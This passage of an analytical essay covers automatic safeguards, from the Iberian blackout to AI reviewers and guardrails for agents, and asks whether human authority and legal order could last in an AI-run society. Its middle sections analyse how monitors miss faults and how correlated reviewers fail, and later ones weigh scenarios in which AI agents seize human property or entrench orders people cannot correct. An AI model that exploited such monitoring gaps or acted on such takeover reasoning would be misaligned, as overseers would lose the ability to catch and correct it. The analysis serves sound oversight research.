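| 12:33:16 | The grid loses another 727 MW near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | It loses 928 MW more across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last cable to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete |

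Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains why the devices acted so readily. Some had thresholds below the required level, and some disconnected their stations instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in most of Europe. Some stations had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, so there was almost no gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which they could disconnect.

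The emergency system worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of power but doesn't reduce excess voltage. The last cable to France kept exporting power at a constant rate, as its settings required, while Spain was running short.

Manual control failed too. Spanish operators had equipment that absorbs reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some of the equipment minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it.

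Automatic protection also kept the failure from spreading deeper into the European grid, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records no significant disturbance beyond Spain, Portugal and a small part of France. The blackout is therefore a poor argument against automation in general. The investigators recommended automatic switching for equipment that operators had controlled by hand. They also wanted grid companies to check the settings of protective devices and investigate every unexpected disconnection, including harmless ones.

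Safeguards for AI agents could interact in the same way. If every firm's trading agents stop buying when prices look wrong, each firm is safer, but the market may have no buyers left. As in the Flash Crash, testing each firm's program separately wouldn't reveal the danger.

### AI tools for financial authorities

Financial authorities could build fast and slow layers for markets. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) propose in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that the authorities run their own AI, link it to banks' AI systems and prepare emergency support that starts automatically.

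An authority's own AI would look for weaknesses and test new rules. Authorities often can't legally share the data they hold, which makes this harder. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest *federated learning*, in which each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's internal numbers. This would expose much less than sharing the records themselves. But researchers have recovered pieces of training data from finished models, so Danielsson and Uthemann are too confident in thinking that outsiders could hardly recover the data from these numbers.

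The links would let the authority's AI query banks' systems about how they would react to a shock, add up the responses and query them again with the combined result. Suppose a bond's price falls by 5%, and each fall makes banks sell, lowering the price by another 0.8 times as much. After two rounds of queries, the predicted total fall is 5 + 4 + 3.2, or 12.2%. With more rounds, it approaches 25%. People can manage only a few rounds, so they might miss more than half of the fall.

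The answers from the banks' systems are useful only if the systems would behave the same way in a crisis. They may not. Jensen and colleagues found in their nuclear scenarios that even the same model can give different answers to the same question. Danielsson and Uthemann also want a registry of the AI systems that financial firms use in critical functions, which would at least show how many banks depend on the same supplier. Spain's grid operators lacked similar information about rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

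Automatic support could prevent a run without the central bank having to lend any money. Suppose a fund is considering selling a bond at 98 and buying it back after a crash, at a total cost of 10 in fees and risk. It gains only if the price falls below 88. If the central bank automatically lends against the bond at 90, other holders have little reason to sell for less, so the fund has little reason to sell at 98. In the model of runs, such a promise, if credible, can remove the outcome in which everyone sells because everyone else is selling.

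The promise of automatic loans from the central bank could also encourage banks to take more risks. To limit this, Danielsson and Uthemann would require banks to pledge assets in advance and have the central bank lend less than those assets are worth. The trigger could still operate when a price has fallen for good reason, which would leave the central bank lending against bad debt.

They would go further and let the central bank's AI choose an intervention during a crisis, either automatically or with a person supervising. But they also warn that AI is least reliable in a crisis, and this applies to the central bank's AI as much as to a commercial bank's. A fixed trigger is cruder, but people can examine it before a crisis.

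Adoption is uneven. Danielsson and Uthemann say that many authorities already use AI to monitor the financial system, but they name none. Federated learning is already used against fraud and money laundering. The closest precedent for the proposed links is a 2024 Bank of England exercise in which firms adjusted their strategies as a simulated crisis developed. Some emergency lending has automatic triggers, but most still depends on human decisions and even committee meetings, as the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes.

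### AI systems that review other AI systems

Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably have to buy their AI from outside companies. If commercial banks buy from those companies too, a central bank's AI may overlook the same dangers as theirs. This problem also affects any firm that uses one AI system to check another.

AI reviewers are useful because they can read every action, while people can read only a sample. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A second AI reviewer could catch some of what the first misses.

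Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1−m)

| How the misses are related | Share that both miss | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1% | 10 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 5.5% | 55 |
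| Identical (ρ = 1) | 10% | 100 |

The second reviewer prevents 90 errors in the first case and none in the last, although its miss rate is the same in both. A firm can tell the cases apart by planting errors and giving the second reviewer the ones that the first missed. If the second reviewer misses 10% of those, the two are independent, but if it misses them all, the second review is redundant.

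Independent reviewers can also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of good actions and either can block an action alone, two independent reviewers block almost 4%. With 10,000 good actions a day, that is 396 false alarms instead of 200, and the clerk who can check 120 payment requests a day would fall even further behind.

Buying the reviewers from different companies may not make them independent, since better models tend to make similar errors. The reviewers may also rely on the same evidence. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read one activity log. If the log is wrong, the fifth monitor adds almost nothing to the other four. Giving the reviewers different evidence may help more, such as the agent's written reasoning for one and the supplier's delivery records for another.

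### What automatic guardrails cannot see

Nagaraj and Lee also model guardrails that track only part of what an agent does. Suppose monitors count the files a coding agent deletes but don't record which ones. If the agent mistakenly deletes customer records instead of test copies, the count looks normal. Adding more counters or checking more often won't reveal the mistake, so the firm needs a different kind of monitor, such as one that records which files are deleted.

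A guardrail can hide a fault in an agent. If a limit stops the agent from spending more than $10,000 a day, its accounts look the same whether it tried to spend $10,000 or $50,000. Monitors should therefore record what an agent attempts before any limit blocks it.

Where a fault is visible, the guardrail must stop it before it does harm. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a faulty trading agent would take 20 seconds to reach its borrowing limit. Monitors check it every tenth of a second. Each check provides only weak evidence, so the monitors need about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, to be confident that something is wrong. Stopping the agent takes another twentieth of a second. If they checked every 30 seconds, the same 35 checks would take more than 17 minutes. The longest interval between checks that would still let them stop the agent in time is a little over half a second.

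Cutting the tolerance for false alarms from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the wait to about seven seconds. If some monitors might be faulty, the firm can use the median reading instead of the average, which a single extreme reading can distort. At the original tolerance, using the median requires about 57% more checks, for a total wait of 5.5 seconds. Both waits are well within the 20 seconds.

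Irreversible acts are harder. In the model, the chance that one happens within a time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

where Λ (lambda) is the average rate at which such acts occur. If the rate is one in 1,000 days, the chance is 31% over a year, whether the firm has one monitor or fifty. Only removing the agent's ability to perform the act reduces it.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the act takes no time, so monitors learn of it only when it is too late. A firm can create a gap between a decision and its effect, for instance by delaying payments or having a second system examine each action first. Nagaraj and Lee accept that such a gap restores some control, and they count creating one as prevention. The formula therefore shows the weakness of watching and reacting, but it doesn't rule out automatic review before an irreversible act, although that review could still miss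 harmful actions. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these figures for illustration, and their simulations test the mathematics, not a working system.

### Whether AI speeds up defence more than danger

Hugging Face used an AI model to help end the July attack, which gives some support to the counterargument that AI also speeds up the detection of dangers.

Danielsson and Uthemann are more pessimistic about deliberate attacks. They describe a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect the whole system. They expect more capable AI to increase the attacker's advantage.

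But AI can also remove weaknesses before attackers find them. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 programs, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw. An attacker needs only one flaw, and the chance that at least one program has one is 63%. If AI review cuts the chance for each program to 0.01%, the chance that any of them is flawed falls to under 10%.

Attackers will use better AI too, and may find flaws that the review missed. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection has to keep improving to keep up with them, whereas removing a dangerous capability from an agent protects against every future attacker who would have exploited it. Their result is theoretical and doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders are gaining in practice.

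The case for fast defence is stronger for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because in an accident nobody is searching for gaps in the defence. The defence still has to be switched on, and OpenAI's monitors were not switched on for the tests that led to the July attack.

### What remains of human authority

If machines make the corrections, people are in charge only to the extent that they can tell good limits from bad ones.

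One view is that people can often keep authority over automatic systems they don't fully understand, because a limit can be much simpler than the behaviour it restricts. An owner who caps her agents' spending at $10,000 a day doesn't have to understand their forecasts. Grid operators don't follow each correction, but they know that the frequency should be 50 hertz, they can measure it themselves, and they can buy more reserves if it strays too often. Medical regulators set doses for drugs whose effects on the body nobody fully understands, and change the doses when patients do badly. On this view, people keep their authority if they choose the aim, can see whether the system achieves it and can change the rules.

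The opposing view is that a right to set limits means little when nobody can predict their effect. People wrote Spain's voltage rules, which left almost no margin for error. A panel of 49 experts took about ten months to explain the collapse, even though engineers understand the physics well. A central bank that relied on its own AI to set limits for banks' AI would be in a weaker position. Officials could reject the AI's advice, but they would take the blame if a crisis followed, so they might soon approve whatever it recommended.

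The first view is right about spending caps and other limits whose results people can check for themselves. The second is more convincing when AI systems propose the limit, measure whether agents obey it and report the results. Grid operators would be in a similar position if they had no frequency meters of their own and had to trust the power stations' readings. To keep real authority in such a system, people would need at least one measurement that doesn't come from the AI systems they are judging. They would also need to try new limits on a small part of the system first, where they could still undo the damage from a bad one.

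## Whether order could last for human lifetimes in an AI-run society

A limit on AI agents that works today may not last until today's children retire. One argument is that it almost certainly won't, because fast agents would fit thousands of years of activity into a human lifetime. A rival argument is that AI could keep institutions unchanged for millions of years, even if people came to hate them.

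### The argument from compressed time

The economist Robin Hanson set out the best-known version in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book imagines a society of "ems", human brains that engineers have scanned and simulated on computers. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Applied to AI agents, the argument has four steps:

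1. Agents that think and transact 1,000 times as fast as people get through 1,000 years of activity in a calendar year.
2. Activity wears institutions out, through disputes, new ideas and changes of leadership.
3. Thirty calendar years therefore bring 30,000 years of wear. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and no legal order has lasted even that long.
4. So a woman of 40 can't count on still having her property and rights at 70.

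Hanson hopes people could live like pensioners in this society, owning much of its wealth and doing none of its work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains why ems (brain emulations) might leave people alone. A rich em who helped seize human property would weaken the law that protects her own, and ems who had retired to a slower speed would want the same protection as people. Hanson concludes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that sharing a workable law with the machines matters more than sharing their values.

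He doesn't promise that this protection would last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) quotes his remark that "it seems hard to offer much assurance" of stability over tens of thousands of em years.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, calculated in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016) that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. That requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed and 30 years to a generation, there would be 33 generations a year, and the yearly risk would be 15%. The risk over 30 calendar years would still exceed 99%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope".

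### Whether running time wears institutions out

The second step of the argument is the weak one, because faster activity doesn't necessarily wear out the institutions that govern it. Between 2005 and 2011, the trading opportunities that the fastest firms raced for became about fourteen times shorter, but shareholders' rights didn't weaken fourteen times as fast. A million routine contracts don't weaken contract law, and may strengthen it by making more firms depend on it. An order is in danger when somebody strong enough to overturn it has a reason to try, for example after a disputed succession or the invention of a new weapon. Faster thinking brings some of these occasions forward, but others depend on slower processes, such as building factories or the aging of voters.

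Suppose an order has a 0.2% chance of collapse each year, and a share f of that risk comes from causes that speed up 1,000 times along with the agents. The yearly rate of collapse becomes

0.002 × (1 − f + 1,000f)

| Share of the risk that speeds up (f) | Chance of collapse within 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 0.1% | 11% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 99.8% |

The compressed-time argument wrongly assumes that all activity wears down the social order, but it doesn't need that assumption. If even a hundredth of the risk rises in proportion to the agents' speed, a person has about an even chance of seeing the order fail within 30 years. Nobody has measured this share. The calculation also leaves out repair, which agents might speed up too.

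Caplan's generations are also a doubtful unit for AI agents. A new generation of ems would grow up with its own loyalties, while copies of one AI model start out alike however long they run. If a "generation" means a new model, and companies release three a year, there would be 90 generations in 30 years. At a 0.5% risk per generation, the total risk is 36%, which is alarming but far from a certainty.

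Caplan doesn't apply compressed time consistently. In a shorter critique on Econlib (2016), he argues that political, technological and social bottlenecks will keep the world economy from ever doubling in a year, however fast ems think. If bottlenecks slow growth that much, they should slow some political upheavals as well. He could answer that a conspiracy requires only thinking, without the mines and power stations that growth depends on. He also thinks the danger depends on the machines' psychology, and he expects people to stay in charge if the machines are psychologically robot-like.

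### Fast trades and fast-changing rules

Speed also affects whether people and agents have reason to keep their promises. Suppose two traders deal with each other repeatedly, and each can honour a deal or cheat. Each earns the following per deal:

| | The other trader honours the deal | The other trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| She honours the deal | 3 | 0 |
| She cheats | 5 | 1 |

In a single deal, cheating pays more whatever the other trader does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a long series, each can adopt a strategy of permanent retaliation, honouring every deal until the other cheats and then cheating forever. Let w be the weight on the next round, meaning how much a payoff next time counts compared with the same payoff now. Honouring every deal is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, or 3/(1−w). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1−w). Honesty pays at least as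 well if

3/(1−w) ≥ 5 + w/(1−w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5.

Faster rounds raise w, the weight of the next payoff, because that payoff arrives sooner. If a trader values money 10% less for each year she has to wait, the next deal has a weight of 0.35 when deals come ten years apart and 0.9 when they come every year. She does better by cheating when deals are ten years apart and by being honest when they are yearly.

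Faster changes in the rules lower w. Retaliation deters cheating only if the same game is still going on when the punishment comes. If a new law or technology has made the relationship worthless by then, the cheat keeps her 5 and loses nothing. If rule changes come at random and each one ends the current game, then, leaving impatience aside, w is the chance that the rules don't change before the next deal.

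| Time between deals | Average time between rule changes | Weight on the next round (w) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 years | 0.99 |
| One month | 3.65 days | Almost zero |
| 44 minutes | 3.65 days | 0.99 |

Deals and rule changes are both 1,000 times as frequent in the last row as in the first, and cooperation is just as safe, so agents might continue to cooperate with one another. The middle row represents a person who still receives her pension once a month while the agents change the rules twice a week.

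Frequent change does further damage if people don't know the new rules. A gambler can plan around dice without knowing the next roll, but not if somebody keeps changing the number of sides. After 1945, nuclear-armed governments had decades to work out what deterrence required, and they still narrowly avoided nuclear war more than once. Alvin Toffler warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that change could come faster than people could adapt. A series of small changes in a familiar direction, such as cheaper shipping, does much less harm than a change that alters what everybody else can do.

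Fast rounds have a drawback when agents retaliate permanently, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If one deal in 10,000 goes wrong by accident, cooperation lasts 833 years on average with monthly deals and ten months with deals every 44 minutes. Fast agents would need a more forgiving strategy, or a court that could tell an accident from a fraud.

### Whose property survives

*AI Rights for Human Safety* uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that, under present law, people and AI systems each do best by permanently disabling the other. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could instead make a long series of small trades that both would want to continue. But retaliation deters AI systems only if it harms them, and people may have little to withhold once agents do nearly all the work.

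A related argument is based on how AI agents would deal with one another. As Daniel Filan puts it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026), property rights have been so useful throughout history that very intelligent AI systems would want them too. An essay from Dwarkesh Podcast adds that AI systems need a reason to support today's laws and contracts, because people's entire stake in the future depends on those laws and contracts surviving.

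The historical evidence for this is good, but it concerns property in general. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, notes that the Roman Republic, Song China and eighteenth-century Britain all had property, under very different laws. Owners can lose everything while property as an institution survives. In 1833, for example, Britain passed a law abolishing slavery in most of its empire, which ended one kind of property and left the rest intact. That was a great moral advance, but AI agents running a society could use the same kind of legal change to stop recognising humans as owners.

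The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to rebuild all their institutions over a long period, and compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. A pensioner can live with such changes as long as the new institutions still provide for her. A useful test of an order's survival is therefore whether particular protections last, such as a person's right to her home.

### The case for permanence

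Finnveden and colleagues think advanced AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. They point out that past regimes fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers joined rebellions, and that AI could remove these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, software doesn't age, and reliably loyal machines wouldn't mutiny. Loyalty probably matters more than ageing, since by one estimate they cite, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

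The first is the exact copying of minds. People can read a constitution after its authors die, but they can't ask the authors about a new problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing entire minds, either simulated people or AI systems trained in the founders' values, so that later generations could start them up and consult them.

Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of corruption each year, and the institution repairs its copies annually by majority vote. The chance that a majority fails in a given year is about three in a million with three copies and one in 100 million with five. As with multiple AI reviewers, most of this benefit disappears if the copies can fail together, for example if the institution sends a faulty update to all of them.

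Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about the second step, faithful execution. It requires solving an easier version of the alignment problem than the one AI companies need to solve today. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check them.

The agents would also have to stay loyal as they learned. The institution could frequently reset them to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions.

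Hanson had already objected to a similar plan in an earlier paper by Carl Shulman, one of the three authors. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* proposed that copies of one trusted em could do short jobs and then be replaced by fresh copies before their loyalties drifted. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that a large mind keeps its values in a small file that engineers can copy separately. He argues that the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, that their values may change as they adapt, and that resetting them discards what they have learned.

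Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution that cared enough about avoiding drift could keep its agents away from troublesome arguments, or halt philosophy and even technology altogether. This solution is unattractive, and the institution might still face questions its founders never settled. For example, if the law gives every person one vote and a simulated person makes a million copies of herself, an exact record of the founders' values may not show how many votes she has.

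The third step is preventing disruption. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power. Gaining that power would probably require an agreement among most of the world's major powers. Natural disasters would seldom threaten such an institution. The researchers cite an estimate that the risk of a natural disaster ending human civilisation is about one in 10,000 per century. Machines with their own energy supply could also survive many years without sunlight.

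Rebels would be a greater danger, but the institution could assign an AI system to watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt this would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space to found a rival. Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because one successful attack on a highly centralised system could do worldwide damage.

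If all three steps hold, they think an order could last for millions of years on Earth, though they argue only that this is feasible, not likely. The third step assumes an institution that competing governments and companies do not have and have not agreed to create, so it leaves out much of what makes today's world unstable.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Finnveden and colleagues argue that compressed time might make people *want* a very durable order, since leaders who expected centuries of upheaval within their own lifetimes would devote a lot of resources to preventing it. Once they had set up inspections and central enforcement, making the order last ten times as long might take little extra effort.

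The same arithmetic applies to the risk of an order that nobody could later change. If each year of agents' activity had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing such an order, 30,000 such years would make it 95% likely. The doubts about running time apply here too.

### Stable and correctable orders

An order is *correctable* if people can discover a fault, agree on a change and put it into effect without first bringing down the whole order. A stable order may not be correctable, since a dictatorship that survives every uprising is also stable. The United States has kept one constitution since 1789 and amended it 27 times. The most important amendment abolished slavery, the constitution's worst fault, but it was ratified only after a civil war, even though the constitution had allowed amendments from the start.

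Finnveden and colleagues want to separate the two properties deliberately. They suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. They acknowledge that their definition of "lock-in" doesn't capture the difference. It depends only on whether the future has become much more predictable, so it covers both a tyrant's rash decision and a thoughtful society that could change its mind but probably won't.

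*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about existing institutions, arguing that markets and democracies have repeatedly outlived predictions of crisis and could keep correcting errors even after AI has transformed the economy. That record is encouraging, but it comes from societies in which humans voted and staffed the courts and armies that carried out the results.

An institution's promise to obey voters is hardest to keep when they want to abolish it. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that aims to keep power, do what its population wants and leave people's beliefs alone. If people decide to replace it, it must give up one of these aims. For the social order to remain correctable, the institution must be willing to give up power. People could practice making such corrections by voting on small changes to the agents' own instructions and checking, without the agents'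 help, that the changes took effect.

An order in which voters can change everything has the opposite problem, because one bad majority could abolish elections. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would remove democracy or the protection of human dignity, making a few things permanent so that voters can keep changing the rest. Such a clause could bind people for far longer than its drafters intended if AI enforced it, so it should cover very little.

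In the repeated game, frequent deals and lasting rules both encourage cooperation. This suggests that a society could combine speed with correction by letting agents trade at any speed under rules that change slowly. If the rules that protect people can change only after a public vote, people also have time to object. However, some rules will be out of date, and agents may find ways around them years before the next vote.

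### How long people should keep the major decisions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could force societies to settle basic questions, such as the rights of digital beings, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano proposes separating the timetable for such decisions from that of AI development. AI development may take years, but he thinks people would naturally take generations to decide whether machines should succeed them. He wants AI systems that can run companies, or even fight wars, on people's behalf without forcing that decision. If developers can't build such systems, he thinks they shouldn't build the technology.

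Christiano said that even a hundred years from now, he would probably still be unhappy with discarding people and starting afresh with machines. He prefers a long series of small improvements, in which each generation grows up with the technology and raises the next one a little better. This keeps options open, which he considers most of what is valuable about humanity's position.

He reached the figure of a hundred years by judgement rather than calculation, but waiting does far more harm for some decisions than for others. If a decision will bind everyone for a million years, a century's delay is only 0.01% of that time. Waiting a century for a new cancer drug would be a disaster for the people who need it. Societies can let agents help develop the drug without letting them decide who rules in the year 3000, so the case for a long wait covers only decisions that later generations couldn't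 reverse.

"People" also has to include more than the owners of the most capable agents. Christiano didn't want either himself or Anthropic to make the decision to hand over control, because humanity as a whole isn't taking part. A small group could keep every major decision in human hands and still create an order that nobody else could correct.

Christiano also warned in the same interview that if countries refuse to use AI in war, a rogue system that ignored the ban would have a growing advantage over them as AI improves. He thought rules against particular dangers, such as limits on access to weapons technology, might work for a very long time but not forever. Even if people reserved permanent decisions for themselves, they would still need fast automatic defences and would have to keep revising what those defences may do.
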